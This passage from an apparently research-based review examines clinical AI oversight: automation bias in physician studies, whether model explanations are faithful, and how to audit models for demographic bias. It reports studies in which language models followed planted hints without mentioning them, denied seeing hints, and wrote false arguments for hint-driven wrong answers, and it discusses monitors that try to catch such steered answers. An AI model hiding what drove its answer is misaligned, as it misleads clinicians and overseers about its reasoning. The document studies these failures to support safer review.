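Compared with the prediction alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, explanations would help on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, but they would still make the remaining errors harder to catch. In one case, the classifier had called a mole melanoma, and the language model wrote that its two halves differed in shape, which a layperson could easily find convincing.

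The 153 primary care physicians in the study did not show this pattern. When they named the most likely condition from a photograph, wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. This is weak evidence that experience helps, because they were right only 11.5% of the time unaided and so had few correct answers to lose. Stronger evidence is that 320 medical students followed the AI more often than the physicians did on the same task. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the effect as fading sharply, though not completely, with clinical training.

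Specialists can also be misled by an answer that appears to have good sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered, saw a language model's answer with citations, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

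The citations helped physicians accept correct advice. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34.0% of the time otherwise. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one did.

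These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the supporting citations. A physician who already found an answer plausible may have been readier to see support in its sources. Still, Chanda and colleagues show why a link to a guideline isn't a complete safeguard, since a reviewer can read the source and become more confident in a wrong answer. Whether an explanation identifies what the model relied on is a separate question.

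### Not knowing, being anchored and not looking

A reviewer can miss a wrong recommendation because they don't know the right answer, because the suggestion draws them away from it (anchoring), or because they never look at the relevant information. Automation bias covers the last two. But a doctor who agrees with a wrong answer isn't necessarily showing automation bias, since they might have made the same mistake alone.

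The counts in the study by Chanda and colleagues make it possible to separate anchoring from not knowing. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions:

| Physician's answer before and after seeing the wrong advice | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Wrong before, wrong after | 44 |
| Right before, changed it | 17 |
| Right before, kept it | 31 |

Physicians therefore ended up with the wrong answer in 61 of the 92 decisions. In 44 of those, they had been wrong before they saw the AI's answer, so lack of knowledge accounted for more of the misses than anchoring did. But anchoring was also substantial, because physicians who had started with the right answer kept it only 65% of the time, well below the 90% catch rate assumed in the earlier example with 1,000 recommendations.

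A physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI may have been influenced by it (automation bias) or may have made the same mistake independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports an experiment that separates these causes. An AI system generated a diagnosis in every consultation, but only some physicians saw it. When the diagnosis was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same one in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%), compared with 19 of 47 (40.4%) for physicians who did not. The 16.5-point difference is an estimate of anchoring, though it could be due to chance (P = 0.09).

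The other experiments isolate the causes of error less well. The trial in Pakistan doesn't separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of losing good advice. Vinas and colleagues removed differences in medical knowledge by inventing the disease, and they showed every physician the recovery data, so their result concerns how people weigh evidence against a label. In the 2023 experiment with the biased model, clinicians may have overlooked the heatmaps, misunderstood them or seen the problem without knowing what to diagnose instead.

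These accuracy scores don't show whether a reviewer looked at the information behind a case. Outside AI, for example, the nurses' mandatory double checks described earlier were mostly a formality. Eye tracking gives more direct evidence of where reviewers look. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* tracked intensive care physicians as they assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and received safe and unsafe AI recommendations. But a physician could look at a blood pressure reading without comparing it with the advice.

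### The cost of rejecting good advice

Rejecting every recommendation would catch all the biased ones but lose the benefit of the correct ones, which can be large. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI help. Of these, 477 (9.1%) were right with AI but had been wrong without it. The AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 (2.3%), so a pathologist who distrusted it by default would have lost far more than they gained.

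AI advice can also bring decisions closer to guidelines. In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023), 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. They answered four questions, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then revise their answers. Average scores against evidence-based guidelines rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the White man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. The advice did not widen the gap between the two patients. The study used only one case. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

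In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, rejecting good advice caused more errors than accepting bad advice. Physicians who were initially wrong rejected a correct answer from the AI 61 times, compared with 17 times when physicians dropped a right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The AI alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by always accepting its answer.

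Always following the AI wouldn't be a good rule everywhere. In the difficult sepsis cases that Sivaraman and colleagues chose, the system was often wrong, and physicians did much better than they would have under that rule. Whether more scepticism helps therefore depends on how often the AI is right in the cases at hand and whether the reviewer can tell when it is right.

Clinicians are often poor at judging when to reject an AI's recommendation. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports 1,300 assessments of ear images in which clinicians gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the two disagreed, the clinicians' final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time if they accepted the AI's recommendation and 31.7% of the time if they rejected it. Rejecting the recommendation may not have caused all the errors that followed, because the AI may have been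 wrong too. But across all the assessments, clinicians corrected 384 mistakes after seeing the AI's diagnosis and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that, with one reasoning model, 27.4% of the outputs physicians trusted were incorrect and 52.9% of those they distrusted were correct. The second figure is based on only about 70 outputs, and stated trust isn't the same as a treatment decision. Even so, simply telling these physicians to be more suspicious could easily have made their judgments worse.

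### Which changes to the review help?

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice gives reviewers an answer to compare with it, but they may still abandon that answer when it is right. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians all answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers after seeing wrong advice.

Xu and colleagues compared showing people the AI's answer before and after they made their own judgment. They counted participants as deferential if they were right about images only when the AI was also right. Showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by an average of 8.4 points among the public, though this could be due to chance. Among primary care physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that saw written explanations. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial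 by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Deciding before seeing the AI's answer is probably still worthwhile because it takes little effort and leaves a record of the reviewer's own view, but the evidence that it improves decisions is weak.

In a blinded review, the reviewer never sees the AI's answer and so can't be anchored by it. Someone else can compare the two answers afterwards. Chanda and colleagues' study suggests how much this would help. In the 92 decisions where the AI was wrong, physicians were right 48 times (52%) before seeing its advice and 31 times (34%) after.

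But blinded review would also produce many false alarms. The physicians initially disagreed with the AI in 171 decisions where it was right and in at least 48 of the 92 where it was wrong. The physician would therefore have been mistaken in between 65% and 78% of the disagreements. A hospital would need a way to settle them, such as a specialist or a further test, and for routine prescriptions that might not be worth the expense.

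A second human reviewer helps most if they work independently of the first and know different things. If they see both the AI's answer and a colleague's approval, they have two suggestions to resist instead of one. A reviewer with the same gaps in knowledge as the first would repeat many of the 44 misses in which the physician had been wrong from the start. The evidence for double-checking medication is weak, so a hospital shouldn't assume that adding a second reviewer makes AI advice much safer.

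In the Pakistan trial, wrong advice still misled some physicians who had received 20 hours of AI training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Longer medical training may offer some protection. In the 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. However, the researchers did not test that difference for statistical significance, and a difference in medical training doesn't show what more AI training would do.

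**Hiding doubtful predictions.** The same experiment tested a system that withheld all of its incorrect predictions, along with a few correct ones, and told clinicians that it was deferring to them. Clinicians' accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% when they saw the incorrect predictions and 62% without AI. They gave unnecessary treatments about as often as they did without AI, but failed to give 42% of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A hospital couldn't do this, so a real system would probably be less reliable at hiding incorrect predictions.

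**Warning about particular answers.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a more promising result. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

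The trial doesn't show which part of the warning mattered, and planted errors may be easier for other models to spot than mistakes that language models tend to share. The traffic light also rates only the recommendation, not the process behind it. If a model correctly diagnosed pneumonia because the patient was over 80, the three raters would probably show a green light.

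## Do the reasons an AI gives show what its recommendation depended on?

Often they don't. If a model diagnoses pneumonia because the patient is over 80 and a reviewer asks why, it may well cite the patient's fever and cough. A language model writes an explanation the same way it writes the rest of its answer, by predicting text, and medical writing usually gives fever and cough as reasons for diagnosing pneumonia.

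An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it names what the output depended on. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has the true explanation to compare with the stated one. Researchers therefore usually test for it by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older language model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and gave a short list of good qualities for each. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. In its explanations it cited skills, personality and age, but never gender. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time, and in one explanation it cited her greater experience. A recruiter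 who read only one of these explanations could easily have accepted it.

Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. They can change or remove a fact in the case, as with the nurses' genders, and compare the effect on the answer with what the explanation implies. They can also plant a cue, such as a note giving an answer, and check whether a model that follows the cue mentions it.

### Heatmaps and unsuspected shortcuts

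Heatmaps helped expose the markers that the COVID-19 classifiers relied on, but DeGrave and colleagues were already looking for shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

The researchers built image classifiers with known shortcuts. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. Other classifiers relied on a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier used its shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to images the classifier had put in other categories. They kept the classifier only if it then switched to the category linked to the shortcut more than 85% of the time.

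The heatmaps usually highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it. But they also tended to highlight it for classifiers that did not rely on it, so a highlighted tag could be a false alarm. When an X-ray had no tag, the heatmaps did not conclusively show that the classifier had learned to use one. They also did not reliably show the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

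Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among people who were not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who were warned, only those using a method that tests for a named concept, such as "striped pattern", gave the shortcut-reliant classifier a median rating of 2.

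*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But there is little evidence that a doctor reading one scan can rely on heatmaps as a safeguard. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a review of 51 studies, linked heatmap-style explanations to more favourable views among clinicians but found a less clear effect on their decisions.

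### Does the model mention a planted cue?

Language models can explain their reasons, and many write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested these explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), they added text to the prompt that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted substantially towards the suggested answer, but their reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. The same review describes later cases in which models denied seeing any hint while using one, so asking a model directly doesn't reliably show whether it used a hint.

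Turpin and colleagues also asked models deliberately ambiguous questions about two people and included weak evidence about what each person was doing. As Matton and colleagues explain, a model that chose based on a stereotype could cite this evidence instead, and the models' explanations sometimes hid social bias this way.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the planted-cue test on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space.

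*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a higher figure for the same DeepSeek model, which described the influence of the paper's cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Reasoning training therefore seems to help, but a single model's rate can vary a great deal between tests.

Another Anthropic experiment more closely resembled a model learning a shortcut in training. The researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer. For example, when a hint pointed to fish as a cause of cancer, a model would argue at length that fish increases the risk.

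These were artificial multiple-choice tests, and the questions were easy enough that the models may not have needed to write out their reasoning to answer them. The researchers suggest that a model working on a harder problem might have to reveal what it used.

### Planted cues in medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that three widely used commercial models also readily followed hints in medical questions without acknowledging them. In a more detailed test, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 exam-style questions. One version of the sentence was an invented clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and another simply asserted that the wrong answer was correct.

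They tested two open models that show their full reasoning, and GPT-5.4, whose developer shows users only the final response. For 1,153 of the questions, an AI judge checked whether the outputs mentioned the added sentence. The judge's labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100 items.

| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong answer after an invented claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
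| Chose the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |
| Chose the wrong answer, among responses that did not mention the claim | 9% | 15% | 2% |
| Chose the wrong answer, among responses that did not mention the assertion | 88% | 72% | 61% |

The bare assertion had more influence than the invented evidence, and the responses mentioned it less often. Based on the last column, GPT-5.4 gave the wrong answer without mentioning the assertion in about 53% of its responses to it (61% of 87%), though a few of these would have been wrong anyway. By contrast, when a response did not mention the invented evidence, the model had usually ignored it.

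This could easily matter in a hospital, where a colleague's mistaken diagnosis may be in the notes that a model reads. The model might repeat the diagnosis and support it with findings from the case, and a doctor could take this for a second opinion. The effect also depended on the sentence's supposed source. A bare assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient.

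The two open models' reasoning was much more informative than their final responses, and mentioned the added sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had a small AI monitor estimate whether something other than the clinical evidence had steered each answer. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 46% of the steered answers from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 18% from any model's final responses. After the researchers told it what signs to look for, these figures rose to 78% and 32%. They had found those signs in the same data, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases.

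Reasoning can pass on a cue's influence without mentioning the cue. The researchers took 40 such passages from R1-14B, cut each one off at different points, and added the opening part to the same question without the misleading sentence. The model then completed the reasoning and answered. When the removed sentence was an invented claim, the model typically reached a 50% chance of giving the wrong answer after about a third of the original reasoning. When it was a bare assertion, this took nearly three quarters. Since the cue was no longer in the question, something in the earlier reasoning must have been pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

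*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is reasonable if "faithful" means only that the stated reasons had some effect, because an explanation can be true but incomplete. But a reviewer looking for a shortcut needs to know about influences the explanation leaves out, such as the hint.

The rates above don't show how often models would disclose a shortcut learned in training, such as giving longer prescriptions to patients who need an interpreter. A planted hint is a sentence in the prompt, so the model could quote it, but a learned habit may not correspond to any sentence the model could point to.

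### Does removing a cited fact change the answer?

Matton and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing two numbers for each fact in a case. One is how often the model's explanations imply that the fact mattered. The other is the fact's effect on the model's answers, which they estimated by removing the fact and asking again:

effect = Σ P′(y) ln[P′(y) / P(y)]

Here P(y) is the probability of answer y for the original case, P′(y) is its probability after the removal, and the sum is over all possible answers. The effect is 0 if the probabilities don't change, and about 0.37 if the model goes from an even split between two answers to 90–10. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across the facts in a case. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the facts with the largest effects, and negative if they mostly cite facts with smaller effects.

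The researchers took 30 medical exam questions that described patients and collected 50 responses to each version of each question. The average scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The uncertainty ranges were wide and overlapped, so the results don't reliably rank the models, all of which are now old. The results do suggest that the models' explanations were only a rough guide to what their answers depended on.

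One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of anorexia who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing fluids and food. Of all the facts in the case, her mental state on arrival (alert and oriented) had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Her mental state is relevant to choosing between outpatient therapy and psychiatric admission, so the explanations were unfaithful, but the factor they omitted was not spurious.

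Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a simpler test on six models and 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and listed the key clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer (21.2% for correct answers and 39.8% for incorrect ones). The researchers take this as a sign that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

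A recommendation can depend on a fact even if removing that fact alone wouldn't change it. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient has at least three of five findings: fever, cough, crackling sounds in the chest, low oxygen and a shadow on the X-ray. It cites every finding that is present. Another model cites the same findings but relies instead on whether the X-ray came from a portable machine.

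| What the model relies on | Findings present and cited | Single removals that change the answer | Does removing all of them change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 5 | 0 of 5 | Yes |
| Number of findings | 3 | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Portable machine | 5 | 0 of 5 | No |

The completely faithful explanation in the first row and the one that hides a shortcut both score zero. Removing one finding at a time measures how close a case is to the point where the answer would change. Clear cases have more findings than the answer needs, and models are more likely to get them right, so correct answers should score lower even if the model uses no shortcuts. As expected, scores were also lower on questions that most of the models got right.

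Removing all the cited findings at once would distinguish the first model from the third. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that other clues can remain after a concept is removed, and suggest removing several together in future work. The test would still be imperfect, because a model might guess correctly from the answer options or from memory of a well-known question.

Some of the answers that changed after a removal could also have changed without one, because the models' answers vary randomly. When the researchers repeated identical questions, the models' average consistency ranged from 73% to 96%. The study does not subtract the rate at which answers change when the identical case is run again. This random variation would be greater for answers the model was unsure of, which are also more likely to be wrong.

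The study's worked example is a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The researchers list "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" among the concepts whose removal changed the model's answer, but neither term appears in the case description as printed. The model inferred both, so it is unclear what the researchers removed. The model also changed its answer when they reworded the same case without removing anything.

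Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81.2% of answers but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Some of this gap may come from different wording, since a single model's lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 14% between runs. The study still gives reviewers reason not to assume that a model's advice would change if one of its stated reasons turned out to be false.

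### Correct answers with unsound reasons

A stated reason can also be medically wrong, and a reviewer can check for this without knowing what the model relied on. To look for such errors, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested four open models, small enough for a hospital to run itself, on the exam that doctors in Spain take to enter specialist training. They asked the models to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each answer option. An AI judge then compared the reasons with physicians' published commentary on 108 questions.

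In 13% to 38% of their correct answers, the models rejected at least one wrong option for an unsound reason. For example, one model correctly chose lung cancer as the cause of a former smoker's newly clubbed fingertips. It rejected pulmonary fibrosis because fibrosis "is not usually associated" with clubbing, but fibrosis is a classic cause. The models were generally no less confident in correct answers that contained such errors.

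These percentages are probably somewhat too high. No physician checked the judge's grading, and the researchers found that the judge could misread a reason for rejecting a negatively worded option. On one question, it marked three of the four models wrong even though they gave the same reason as the physician.

Asking for reasons also made the models less accurate. Gemma-3-27B got 77% of these questions right when it gave only an answer, but 62% when it had to explain every option. The other three models lost 4 or 5 percentage points. If a hospital tests a model without explanations and then turns them on for its doctors, the model may be less accurate than it was in testing.

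*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) reports a higher rate of flawed reasoning, in 50% to 69% of the correct answers three small models gave to mathematics, general knowledge and science questions. Three AI judges scored each step as right (1), partly flawed (0.5) or wrong (0), and Advani counted an answer's reasoning as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. This threshold is strict, because an answer with one right step and one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and would count as flawed.

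On a sample of 500 steps, the judges' agreement was 0.657, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is fairly good, but like the panels discussed earlier, these judges could agree because they make the same mistakes. Advani's figures also may not apply to larger models or to medicine.

An unsound reason doesn't prove that the model reached its answer badly. The model that was wrong about fibrosis may still have chosen lung cancer because of the patient's smoking history. Sometimes, though, the written steps can't have produced the answer. In Advani's example, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model must have got 12 another way.

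### Explanations a reviewer can check

An unfaithful explanation can still be useful if it helps the reviewer check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. If an AI says only that the maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If the AI also draws a path, the person can follow it, and it makes no difference whether the AI found the path by searching or invented it afterwards. However, a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out.

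Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experiments in which people made decisions with AI explanations. They judged that the explanations in five experiments let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the explanations mostly described which features had influenced the AI. The person and the AI together did not outperform both alone in 21 of these. They did in the other three, but people did just as well when shown only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but five successes are not many, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published.

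An explanation that a doctor can check would point to facts outside the AI's own text. For example, a model might advise against verapamil because the patient has heart failure, and cite the entry in the patient's record and the relevant line of the guideline. The doctor can look up both, but this helps only if the doctor judges correctly what each source supports, as the citations in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues illustrate.

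An explanation can show that a treatment is acceptable without showing that it is better than the other acceptable treatments. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest one. A person who sees only the path to that exit can't confirm that it is the nearest, because they also need to see the paths to the other two. A guideline passage that permits doxycycline can't show that it suits a patient better than clarithromycin. The explanation would have to compare the two drugs for that patient, using facts the doctor can confirm.

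Some faithful explanations don't help people check an AI's answer. A doctor who saw every number in a large statistical model would still have no practical way to tell whether its prediction was right. For a single decision, Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than being able to verify the answer. They accept that faithful explanations can help people learn what an AI is good at, and that explanations can help developers find faults.

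Shortcuts are one of those faults. If the model had really advised against verapamil because the patient was over 80, the doctor could still confirm the heart failure and would have no reason to suspect that age had affected the advice.

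## What can comparing many outputs reveal that a single output cannot?

Comparing outputs can reveal whether a detail that shouldn't matter changes what a model recommends. A doctor who reads one answer advising against verapamil can't tell whether the patient's age influenced it. But the doctor could change the age from 82 to 60, run the case again, and see whether the advice changes.

An auditor can compare outputs for edited copies of a case (a paired test) or for real cases sorted by group or hospital. Rechecking a random sample of outputs that passed review can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

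### How a paired test works

A paired test runs the same case twice with one detail changed. In practice, an auditor would:

1. Choose a detail that should not affect the answer, such as whether the patient needs an interpreter.
2. Write two versions of each case that differ only in that detail.
3. Run each version several times, in separate conversations.
4. Record the whole recommendation, including the dose and length of treatment.
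5. Count how often the two versions get different recommendations, and which version gets more treatment.
6. Compare this with how often the model changes its answer when the identical case is run again.

The invented model described earlier, which gave longer prescriptions to patients who needed an interpreter, would fail this test even though every prescription was within the guideline. If the auditor added an interpreter to a case and changed nothing else, the prescription would go from one week to two, and the auditor would know that the interpreter caused the change.

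What a comparison reveals depends heavily on the cases chosen. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 1,152 invented cases to ten versions of language models from five families. Within each matched pair of cases, only the opening description of the patient differed. The models diagnosed anorexia almost every time when the symptoms clearly met the criteria, however the patient was described. When the researchers made the symptoms vaguer, the models diagnosed it only 23.6% of the time on average, and the description of the patient had a large effect.

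In the vaguer cases, the odds of a depression diagnosis were 6.09 times as high for Black patients as for White patients with the same symptoms. If 20% of White patients got the diagnosis, for example, about 60% of Black patients would, making it three times as likely, not six. An audit that used only the clear cases would have missed this very large difference.

### How often the answer changes anyway

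Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to an identical case. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it by running 16 invented cases through a clinical AI system ten times each. In each run, the system made six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Comparing every pair of runs gave 45 comparisons per decision for each case, or 4,320 in total, and the decisions differed in 374 of them (8.7%).

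The noise floor varied widely between decisions. It was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug, perhaps because the researchers had given the system no criteria for caution. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the developer nor the size of the model predicted it, so an auditor has to measure the floor for the particular system and decision.

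Subtracting the noise floor from the rate of changed answers can miss a real effect. Suppose a model offers an opioid in 60% of runs when a case describes a White patient and in 70% when it describes a Black patient. Two runs of the White version will differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time, which is the noise floor. One run of each version will differ (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 46% of the time. The subtraction gives −2 percentage points, even though changing the patient's race changes the rate of opioid offers by 10 points.

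Bellibatlu and colleagues give the general rule for a yes-or-no decision:

expected change rate = average of the two noise floors + (difference in probability)²

In this example, the noise floors are 48% and 42%, which average 45%. The ten-point difference adds only one percentage point (0.1²) to the change rate. So a change rate no higher than the noise floor is not evidence that the model treats both patients alike.

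Counting how many changes go in each direction is much more informative. In 1,000 pairs, the auditor should expect about 280 in which only the Black patient gets the opioid and 180 in which only the White patient does. If race had no effect, the two numbers would be about equal, and a split this uneven would occur by chance only a few times in a million. But with 100 pairs, the expected split would be 28 to 18, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

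Counting how often recommendations change in each direction can still miss effects that cancel out. If race made an opioid recommendation more likely for patients with back pain and less likely for those with broken bones, the totals could be equal. To detect these effects, the auditor would have to run each version of each case many times.

Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer always repeated their decisions, but a model they reached through an online service still changed its decision 2.3% of the time. A hospital should also test the temperature it uses, because at zero a model gives only its most probable answer. A shift in an answer's probability from 60% to 70% would therefore not change the output, while a smaller shift from 49% to 51%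 would reverse it.

An early trial by the same researchers shows how easily noise can look like bias. With only four cases, the system changed 5 of 24 decisions when the patient's description stayed the same, and 6 of 24 when the patient was instead described as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Without the first comparison, the 6 changes could have been reported as evidence of bias. The 5 changes were not purely noise either, because the researchers had reworded part of one prompt after a refusal.

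### Two audits that seem to disagree

Two audits from autumn 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about whether a patient's demographic details affect AI answers. In *Beyond Accuracy*, adding a phrase about the patient's race and sex changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 1,386 comparisons between patients in pain and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests.

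The 20.3% probably overstates the effect of race and sex, because the researchers did not report or subtract the rate at which answers change when the same question is repeated. They ran the medical models at a temperature of 0.7, which allows random variation. In their separate study of models' stated reasons, described earlier, average consistency on identical questions was between 73% and 96%.

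The added phrases also changed more about the question than the patient's race and sex. The researchers compared questions with an added phrase to questions without one, so part of the effect could have come from adding any text. Some phrases also contradicted the case, such as one that introduced a 45-year-old white man just before a description of a 25-year-old woman with double vision. A model may have changed its answer because the question no longer made clear who the patient was.

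The paper's change rates are also inconsistent. The rates for the six models range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Each model contributed 900 comparisons, so this average should equal the overall rate, but the paper gives that as 20.3%.

Young and Matthews designed their audit to avoid several of these problems. They tested 24 set-ups of 17 models on six cases of their own, and they also tested most of the set-ups on 50 cases that a clinician had written for Q-Pain. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races and two sexes. They recorded the model's rating of how severe the pain was, whether it recommended an opioid and, for the Q-Pain cases, whether it chose the high dose. They compared the results for the White man with those for the other seven patients.

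With 1,386 comparisons, some will look significant by chance. A difference usually counts as significant if one at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. If no real differences existed and the tests were independent, about 69 would pass, but only 25 did. The tests were not independent, because they reused the same White man's results, so 69 is only a rough guide.

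The researchers corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among accepted results. The more tests there are, the stronger each result has to be. For all 25 to pass together at the 5% level, the weakest would have needed a p-value of at most 25/1,386 × 0.05, or about 0.0009. None of the 1,386 results passed.

A less strict correction, applied within each set-up and outcome, left six significant differences. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the White man's or offered a Black patient an opioid more often. The differences in pain ratings were small, at most 0.17 points out of 10, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered Black patients an opioid about 10 percentage points more often.

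### Why finding no difference doesn't prove there is none

A test can miss a real difference if it has too few cases or the results vary too much. To argue that a difference is negligible, researchers have to choose the largest difference they would ignore and show that all the plausible values lie below it.

Young and Matthews could rule out differences of one point or more in all the pain ratings they compared, and differences of a quarter of a point or more in 237 of the 238 comparisons from the Q-Pain cases. The opioid results were less certain. In the part of the study that used only their own six cases and four models, they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

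On the Q-Pain cases, 9 of 17 set-ups offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so the test had little chance of finding that they offered one to another patient more often. Roy and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with the answer being yes for almost every patient. The first version of the researchers' own cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied that number in 61% to 100% of responses. That version would have found no bias in pain ratings because the models were not assessing the pain.

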